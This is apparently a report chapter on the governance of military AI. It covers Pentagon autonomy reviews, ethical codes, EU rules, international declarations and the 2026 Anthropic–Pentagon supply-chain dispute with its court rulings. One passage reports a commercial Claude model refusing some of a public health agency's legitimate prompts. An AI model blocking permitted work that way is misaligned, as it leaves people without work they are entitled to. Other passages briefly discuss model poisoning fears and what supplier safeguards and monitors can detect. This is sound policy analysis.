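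Suppose a drone maker updates its software every month, and three of the year's updates change the drone enough to need new approval. With two reviews for each change and three officials in each review, the army would need 18 approvals a year from some of the busiest people in the Pentagon. In Ukraine, a new form of jamming could make the software obsolete before they decided. A programme manager might reasonably choose a less capable semi-autonomous design to avoid the wait.

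The 2023 revision tried to reduce this problem by adding a flow chart showing which weapons need review and creating the working group to answer questions. The officials could also reduce repeat reviews by approving a wide range of targets and conditions at the start, if the tests justified it. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts found the new version clearer and saw no major new limits in it. Lawfare likewise judged that little had changed in substance.

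Opponents of autonomous weapons think the process is too weak. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. It also wants the United States to adopt national law and support a treaty. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and how it would stop enemies from manipulating the weapons to cause friendly fire.

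Other papers focus on the definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software linking sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, officials might review a drone but not the network that assigns its targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to tighten the existing definitions. CSIS's broader definition would cover more of the process that leads to a strike, but it would also give the same few officials more systems to review.

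Both complaints could be right, because the process may be slow for a munition that goes through two full reviews and weak for one that a service has classified as exempt. Reviews would be faster if the department handled routine software changes at a lower level, using a fixed set of tests. The exemptions would be harder to abuse if someone outside the service seeking the weapon had to confirm them.

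There is little evidence for either complaint. No public figures show how long the reviews take, how many weapons have failed them, or how many programmes changed their designs to avoid review. The Pentagon could publish yearly totals without naming any weapons, and an enemy would learn almost nothing from them.

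## Ethical principles and political declarations on military AI

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons but not software that only nominates targets. The Pentagon's ethical principles of February 2020 apply to all its AI. NATO adopted a similar code in 2021 and Britain did so in 2022, and since 2023 groups of governments have signed declarations on military AI. None of these texts is a treaty. Their effect depends largely on whether an official has to check projects against them and can withhold approval or money.

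### Three codes compared

A May 2021 US Department of Defense memo, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, reaffirmed that the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO (2022) lists six principles that its members have committed to follow, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five.

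| Subject | Pentagon (2020) | NATO (2021) | Britain (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible | Nearly the same, plus clear human responsibility | Human responsibility is clearly established, with defined means of human control |
| Understanding | Relevant staff understand the technology; methods and data are auditable | Applications are appropriately understandable and transparent | Relevant people understand systems and their outputs, and the design makes this possible |
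| Testing | Within well-defined uses, over the whole life of the system | Nearly the same, plus certification | Systems are "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" |
| Stopping a system | People can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves | Nearly the same | No separate principle |
| Bias | Deliberate steps to minimise it | Proactive steps to minimise it | Covers unintended harm as well as bias |
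| Law | No separate principle | Use complies with national and international law | No separate principle |
| Effects on people | No separate principle | No separate principle | Officials assess good and bad effects over the system's life |

NATO borrowed much of the Pentagon's wording for its AI principles. The main difference in Britain's code is its concern for the people a system affects, including the targets of military action. None of the three documents requires a person to approve each attack.

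### What the words require

The Pentagon's "responsible" principle requires staff to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use, so nobody can blame the software alone. But the principle does not assign responsibility for particular errors, and an engineer, an analyst and a commander could each blame the others. Like Directive 3000.09, it does not define "appropriate".

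The "traceable" principle mainly concerns how a system was built. It requires that staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that auditors can examine its methods, data sources and documentation. An army could keep excellent records of its software's training data without recording how long analysts spent on each target. The principle also gives outsiders no right to information.

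"Governable" is the most concrete principle. As reproduced in AQMEN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it requires engineers to give a system the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to "disengage or deactivate" the system if it shows unintended behaviour. Deactivation is easy for software on a server but not for a munition that has lost its radio link. The principle also helps only if someone notices the problem, and a program that ranks a school as a target because of an old record may be working as its designers intended.

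Ethical principles need a step at which someone applies them if they are to have any effect. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines whether the Pentagon's rules for buying software include such a step, using a hypothetical targeting-system programme. The programme's manager must follow the department's responsible AI policy, but the buying rules include no fixed check before the execution phase that meaningful human oversight is technically possible. The gap matters most for software that only nominates targets, because no senior review covers it either.

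### Which codes still stand

NATO still presents its six principles as current. It revised its AI strategy in July 2024 and made implementing them a priority, according to NATO (2024). Britain's principles also remain in place, and a detailed directive now implements them.

The American position is less clear. The Pentagon's website keeps the announcement *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* in a historical collection. Archiving the announcement does not revoke the principles, and no public order appears to have withdrawn them. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog, treats the principles as the basis of the department's approach.

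The department has nevertheless changed what it means by "Responsible AI". Under its January 2026 strategy, according to GAO, the term includes using models free of supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Defense One (2026) quotes the relevant heading as "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The ethical principles are not in a statute, so the board could presumably waive checks that rest on them.

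In NSPM-11, the White House told the department to align all its relevant policies with the memorandum, which does not mention the 2020 principles. The memorandum's accountability paragraph covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, but does not mention civilians in a war zone.

GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets of responsible AI, which put the principles into practice. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The ten projects are a small sample of the 378 uses of AI that the department had counted by February, and some were at an early stage. The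 division that supports responsible AI across the department had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

### From principle to requirement in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, turns Britain's principles into instructions. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

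Suppose the British Army wanted the invented munition that searches farmland for rocket launchers. The reliability principle would produce roughly these requirements:

- The project must define the conditions in which the munition is meant to work, such as snow-free farmland in daylight, and tell operators and risk owners what they are.
- It must put limits on the munition's behaviour, which may be limits of area, time or function.
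- It must set performance targets and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk.
- It must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, with a separate team doing the verification.
- Tests must cover realistic edge cases and show that the munition behaves safely outside its intended conditions.
- After retraining, testers must check old abilities as well as new ones.

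Under the last requirement, the project would have to test a retrained network whether or not anyone thought the change substantial. The American directive leaves open whether such a network needs testing. Like the directive, JSP 936 sets no numerical error rate, and the risk owner judges whether the evidence is good enough.

Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its executive board must send the ministry's second most senior civil servant an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. The level of approval a project needs depends on its ethical risk.

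| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The service or organisation that runs the project |

The rating measures the risk that remains if safeguards work as intended, which could be a serious weakness for targeting software. A project might list a human reviewer as the safeguard against wrong targets, assume the reviewer catches most of them, and so need only lower-level approval. The evidence on automation bias is a reason to test that assumption before accepting the rating.

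JSP 936 requires development or deployment to halt if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or a catastrophic risk is present. A system operating outside acceptable bounds must leave service until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. JSP 936 does not specify who orders the halt. That person is probably not the Responsible AI Senior Officer, since the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that these officers set up governance and do not test, certify or deploy particular systems. The officials who approve a project can refuse it, but a junior engineer who spots a fault would have to persuade someone higher up.

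The directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state", and projects that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the added risk. Part 2, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for people developing military AI.

*Laying the Groundwork* describes the system after its first year. Seventeen organisations had nominated officers, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry called its progress "formative", and every officer's statement identified a shortage of qualified staff. The report relies on the organisations' own statements and does not give the number of projects refused, changed or halted, so it shows that Britain has built a procedure but not whether the procedure catches bad projects. The report also notes a pressing need for more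 consistent contract terms, and CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends redesigning contracts to fit how AI works.

### France's two categories

France allows or rejects weapons according to how autonomous they are. Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said in 2019 that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine acting fully autonomously and beyond all human control. In April 2021 the ministry's ethics committee defined this position more precisely.

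The committee rejected "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, which it defined as weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, including rules on engaging targets, and can act without any assessment by military command. It accepted "partially autonomous" weapons, which may identify and engage targets within limits that commanders set. Commanders were to specify the types of target, the area and the duration for each mission, and the weapon was not to assign itself a new mission without their approval.

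France's position would permit Harpy, although nobody approves its strike, because it follows rules that people loaded before launch. France therefore rejects a much narrower category of weapons than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests. That category is still wider than the one China calls unacceptable, because it can include weapons that do not kill indiscriminately. France's conditions on permitted weapons probably matter more in practice, because they apply to weapons it might buy.

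### Two EU rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to its preamble, international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force, and national security remains the responsibility of member states. A company that sells the same image-recognition program to an army and a hospital must follow the Act for the hospital's version.

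The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems generally require two competent people to confirm a match from remote facial recognition before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for the police. Because the Act excludes military uses, an army that used similar software to choose whom to attack would have no such duty under it. The law of war would require the army to verify the target, but it does not specify how many people must do so.

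The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, has a more enforceable rule. Its 2021 regulation bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against humans. Countermeasures and early-warning systems remain eligible. The European Commission can enforce the rule without action by a court, treaty body or foreign government, because it screens proposals for ethical problems before it signs a grant. A consortium with a forbidden design should therefore never receive the money.

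Under this wording, a munition that targets empty vehicles would be eligible, and it is unclear whether hitting a tank with a crew inside counts as a strike against humans. The rule also requires only the "possibility" of human control, so a design with an approval mode might qualify even if an army later switched the mode off. And a government can still pay for an excluded weapon from its own budget. The fund has about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, or a little over €1 billion a year, while EU members spent about €343 billion on defence in 2024. The rule could still influence designs, because companies that want European grants have a reason to build in human control from the start.

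### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but China, Russia and India had not.

Endorsing states agree that they should take ten measures. They should use steps such as legal reviews to ensure that military AI complies with international law, and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons. They should also:

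- minimise unintended bias
- take appropriate care
- keep methods and data auditable by defence staff
- train users to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias
- give each system a well-defined use
- test it throughout its life
- build in safeguards, such as the ability to deactivate it

The declaration's remaining measure is to adopt and implement such principles. Much of the declaration repeats the Pentagon's own code, so it added little to US policy, but it was a useful checklist for countries without a policy on military AI. It covers decision-support software as well as weapons, and its measure on automation bias applies directly to analysts who approve targets. However, it has no inspections or reporting requirements, and a state can endorse it without changing any of its systems. Endorsing governments met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups on assurance,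 accountability and oversight, where officials could compare their practices.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also invites companies, academics and campaigners. Figures from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, show that support has fallen.

| Summit | Outcome | Endorsements | United States | China |
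|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 by late February, later 45 | No | No |

At the A Coruña summit, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The later list of signatories in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) includes Britain, France, Germany, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine. It does not include Russia, India or Israel, nor Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia.

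The Hague text mainly urged governments to treat the subject as a priority. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the Seoul Blueprint as setting out principles on legal compliance, accountability and meaningful human control. The Blueprint itself used softer wording, calling for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on judgement and control over the use of force.

The A Coruña document, REAIM (2026), gives more practical detail. It invites states and companies to train operators before they use a system, keep audit trails, report incidents, test each system for defined uses and consider naming an official responsible for AI. It also says that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the degree of human involvement should take account of training and fatigue. This is helpful because the UN drafts do not cover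 decision-support systems. Audit trails would also give an army the records needed to settle disputes like the one over Lavender.

Many of the verbs are weak, however. States are to "consider" risk assessments and crisis-communication arrangements, and to share information where national security allows. The text contains no deadlines or requests for progress reports, and it never uses the phrase "human control". RSIS doubts whether there will be a fourth summit and argues that any future one must move beyond outcome documents.

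### Keeping people in control of nuclear weapons

Britain, France and the United States pledged in 2022 to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The first version of the Political Declaration contained similar wording, but the November 2023 version omitted it. The Seoul Blueprint later included similar wording, but the A Coruña document does not mention nuclear weapons.

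On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the two countries' first such statement together. Each government published it in its own account of the meeting, and there was no treaty, inspection or follow-up procedure. Russia had made no comparable public pledge by then.

The 2022 pledge covers more than the Lima statement. Suppose a president received a warning of incoming missiles, generated by software from satellite and radar data, and had six minutes to respond. The Lima wording would allow this, because a person makes the decision. The 2022 pledge also covers "informing" the decision, so people would have to take part in judging whether the warning was real. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, did this in 1983, when he correctly judged that a system's report of incoming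 American missiles was a false alarm. The Lima statement would not protect a role like his, only the leader's. Given how people under time pressure treat a machine's advice, the role of checking the warning may be more important.

Both promises are hard to verify because states keep their command systems secret and satellites cannot photograph software. The promises can also lapse without an explicit announcement. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework alongside National Security Memorandum-25 that forbade agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop from these nuclear decisions. In June 2026 the White House rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", in a text that does not mention nuclear weapons. This appears to have ended the ban, unless the replacement policy or the classified annex restores it. Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2025 still states,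 as policy, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

### Shared practice or a substitute for law

Supporters of non-binding texts argue that they spread good practice faster than a treaty could, and the record gives some support for this. Governments negotiated the revised Political Declaration within a year, while the Geneva talks, which began in 2014, had still not produced a treaty by then. The Pentagon's 2020 code included the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system, and NATO adopted the same provision in 2021, followed by the Political Declaration in 2023. Britain's directive gave officials forms to complete and people to consult. Allies also have a practical reason to agree on testing and training, since their forces fight side by side and can hit each other by mistake, as when a Patriot battery shot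 down a British Tornado.

Critics fear that governments sign political declarations on military AI to avoid binding rules. The concern is reasonable, because in 2021 the United States opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons and proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. But Austria and Pakistan both endorsed the A Coruña document and still want a binding instrument, so signing does not necessarily mean that a state opposes binding rules.

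The stronger objection is that a government can drop these commitments whenever they become inconvenient. The United States launched a declaration at the first REAIM summit, but within three years it had stayed out of the third summit's text and redefined "Responsible AI" by memo. Neither step broke any law or required notice. Countries can leave treaties too, as five European countries recently did with the convention banning anti-personnel mines. But they had to give six months' notice, and a country at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends. That delay would matter for autonomous weapons, because a government is most likely to abandon restraint during a war.

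No public evidence shows that any state has cancelled or redesigned a weapon because of a declaration. The clearest effects come from rules applied to specific projects, such as Britain's approval levels and the European Defence Fund's conditions, but the results are mostly unpublished. The states that endorsed the A Coruña document could supply some of the missing evidence by reporting each year how many military AI projects they reviewed, changed and stopped.

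## Limits that AI companies place on military use

Governments limit their own use of military AI through ethical codes and declarations, and the companies that supply the AI can add their own limits. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that companies stop doing so. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, kept two restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled it a risk to national security. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose, though OpenAI and Google attached some conditions.

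### What a supplier can see and stop

An AI company can limit military use of its product by publishing a usage policy that lists forbidden uses, writing limits into a contract, building safeguards into the product, placing its own staff alongside the users, or refusing to sell. Classified networks weaken most of these methods because the company usually cannot see what happens on them.

Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon shows how hard it is for a company to enforce a written limit on military use. The usage policy for Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security agencies, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), this limit was purely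 contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. A monitoring program scored each prompt for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous attack, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from the Pentagon, a contractor or a leak.

Training a model to refuse certain requests restricts its use even when the supplier is not monitoring it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The refusals acted as a safeguard but also blocked legitimate work.

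| Method | What it can detect on a classified network | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy or contract clause | Nothing by itself | Nothing directly, but the supplier can end the contract if it learns of a breach |
| Training the model to refuse | Forbidden requests that are recognisable from the prompt | Those requests, without any contact with the supplier |
| Classifiers (programs that scan requests and answers) | Suspicious requests, if the supplier can read the results | Requests that the classifier has the power to block |
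| Supplier's staff with security clearances | Whatever the customer lets them see | Nothing directly, but they can object or warn the company |
| Refusal to sell | No detection needed | The supplier's own contribution, but not a rival's |

Autonomous weapons are especially hard for software safeguards to detect. Suppose an officer asks a model to rank 50 vehicles by military value, and another program sends the coordinates of the top ten to armed drones. The request looks the same whether or not a person checks the list before the coordinates are sent. Only someone who knows how the whole system works could tell whether that check happens, so staff with security clearances may be more useful here than a classifier.

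### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) issued an AI strategy that required every contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by 8 July, to keep suppliers from restricting military use (Department of War, 2026). The strategy also made delivery of new models within 30 days of public release a main buying criterion. This gives suppliers some leverage, because they can withhold a new model even if they cannot recall an old one.

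One of the strategy's seven priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps in an attack). The memo does not specify whether a person would approve each strike, but a supplier's ban on autonomous weapons could affect the project.

The department had been negotiating with Anthropic since the autumn of 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving AI to three million staff. It asked Anthropic to remove all of the company's restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but wanted to keep the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

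In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the company's limits on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which "take humans out of the loop entirely", might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to improve reliability, and the department had not accepted. His objection to surveillance was mainly moral. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

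Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and the weapons restriction did not cover software that proposes targets for people to approve. Claude's reported work with Maven in the Iran campaign was therefore apparently compatible with the restriction.

### From negotiation to designation

On 24 February Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, pointing out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another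 supplier.

The two sides seemed to disagree more about who would make the final decisions than about how to use AI. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The only analysis supporting it was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, had sought a role in approving operational decisions,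 and had become hostile in the press. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Michael later said the claim about an approval role came from a meeting in December. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department there that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic wrote in March that no private company should be involved in operational decision-making, and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

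Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to it. A supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model has little choice but to ask, yet the Pentagon treated the question as a sign of disloyalty.

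### The California ruling

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. One law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage those systems. Anthropic challenged its designation under that law, together with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, in a federal court in California.

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric in their posts, and Michael had cited Anthropic's statements to the press in his memo as a reason to distrust it. The department had recorded no supply-chain concern before the dispute became public. Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice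 and a chance to respond, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not the covert sabotage the law describes.

During the lawsuit, the government stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use and argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future one. Lin noted that the department tests each new model before using it and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

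The ruling protects a supplier's right to argue publicly about military AI, but it doesn't give the supplier a right to impose limits on military use, and the Pentagon can still buy from another company.

### The appeals ruling and what followed

The second designation was based on a 2018 supply-chain law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) that sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The law covers the risk that anyone, not only an adversary, might manipulate a product. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

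On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, the two judges in the majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

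The rulings differ partly because of the two laws and partly because the courts deferred to the defense secretary to different degrees. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its models and found none, while the appeals court was reluctant to second-guess a security judgement in wartime. Together, the rulings set aside the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but left Claude's exclusion from Pentagon systems in place.

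On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, an industry association, makes a similar complaint and warns of uncertainty for other contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

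### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Claude was the only AI model on the military's most sensitive classified systems until February 2026, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI agreed to the Pentagon's terms before Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of the deadline, and Google followed in late April.

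OpenAI has published the main clauses of its agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google's contract is classified, and outsiders know about it only from an anonymous source, as Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* gives the contract's reported wording. A defence official confirmed xAI's agreement, but none of its text appears to be public.

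| Subject | OpenAI | Google (reported) | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful use" |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | The AI "should not be used for" them, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control | No limit made public |
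| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | The AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight and control | No limit made public |
| Supplier's control | Cloud only, with OpenAI's own safeguards and cleared staff; OpenAI can end the contract after a breach | No right to veto lawful operational decisions | Nothing made public |

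OpenAI says its red line is that its technology must not be used to direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause is much weaker, because it applies only where some other rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 allows weapons to attack without a person monitoring them, so the clause might not restrict a weapon that officials had approved on those terms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* also judged that the public commitment by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was weaker than Anthropic's and close to existing Pentagon policy.

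OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen its limits. The published text only partly supports this, because it cites the January 2023 version of the directive in a sentence about testing but gives no date in the clause on human control. Even if the contract does lock in the current policy, that policy permits autonomous weapons.

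The technical limits are more substantial. OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, can update its own classifiers, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. A munition that must keep working when its radio link is jammed does need one, but a drone with a working link could receive its targets from a model in a data centre. A cloud-only contract therefore rules out only some autonomous weapons.

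This arrangement also gives OpenAI more technical control over a model in use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon called Anthropic dangerous partly because it might interfere during an operation, although Anthropic had no way to do so. The Pentagon then accepted a supplier that runs safeguards on the live system. It may have done so because OpenAI had agreed to allow all lawful uses and the Pentagon trusted it not to block them with those safeguards.

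Google's reported clause covers target selection, which OpenAI's does not mention, so it might extend to software that nominates targets. But "should not" reads more like a recommendation than a prohibition, and "appropriate" is as vague here as in the directive. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites critics who say such commitments rely on language that is not legally binding.

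The surveillance clause is the strongest in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Three days after signing, the two added wording that covers commercially acquired personal data, the gap Amodei had described. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for collecting data on Americans by accident. Even so, the Pentagon seems to have accepted a limit on something the law permits, which makes it harder to argue that it could never accept such a limit from Anthropic.

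### Google's weapons pledge

Google had once promised much stricter limits. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June it published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. Google said it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

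In February 2025 Google removed the list of AI applications it had pledged not to pursue, which included weapons. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the revised principles, Google promised appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Google could make the change without outside agreement because the pledge was not a contract.

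Even Google's old pledge might not have prevented the 2026 deal, because injuring people is not the main purpose of Gemini, its general-purpose model. The military could still use Gemini to help select targets. A pledge about a product's purpose works better for specialised technology. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Two months later it signed the Gemini contract despite strong opposition from employees (Fortune, 2026).

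The 2018 protest did not stop Maven, because other companies, including Palantir, took over the work. A company that refuses to sell can delay a project or keep its best engineers off it, but is unlikely to end a program that the government wants and others can build.

### What "lawful" excludes

A contract that permits any lawful use still excludes deliberate attacks on civilians, attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and weapons prohibited by a treaty that binds the United States. It does not exclude autonomous weapons as a category, because no law in force bans them, and the Pentagon's requirement that senior officials review such weapons is only department policy.

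The military customer decides which uses are lawful, often in secret. Pentagon lawyers might approve an attack that the International Committee of the Red Cross would consider indiscriminate, and the software supplier would probably never learn of it.

An advantage of the phrase "lawful use" is that its meaning changes with the law. If Congress passed the Senate committee's proposal to make human judgment a legal requirement, every "lawful use" contract would become stricter without renegotiation. A treaty would have the same effect if the United States joined it. Looser laws would make the contracts looser, so a supplier that wants a fixed limit has to write it into the contract.

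### Should the government or the maker decide?

The government's case is partly about democracy, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. It is also practical, because a commander cannot plan around a supplier that might withhold consent. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, the real-time telephone call is the best example, because an officer facing a drone attack at night should not have to depend on reaching a company executive.

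The argument is weaker against a restriction that both sides know about in advance. The Pentagon can decline to buy a model it cannot use as it wishes, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. A supplier's limit works like a veto only when there is no substitute. Concern about a veto was reasonable while Claude was the only model on the most sensitive systems, but less so after the agreements with xAI, OpenAI and Google. The appeal to elected government is also incomplete, because the rule that suppliers must accept all lawful uses comes from a memo by Hegseth, and Congress has not required it.

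Amodei defended Anthropic's proposals to the department by saying they came from understanding how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Makers of other equipment set limits, such as a crane's maximum load, for similar reasons, and a buyer who exceeds them takes on the risk. But with weapons, much of the risk falls on civilians and friendly troops who never agreed to it.

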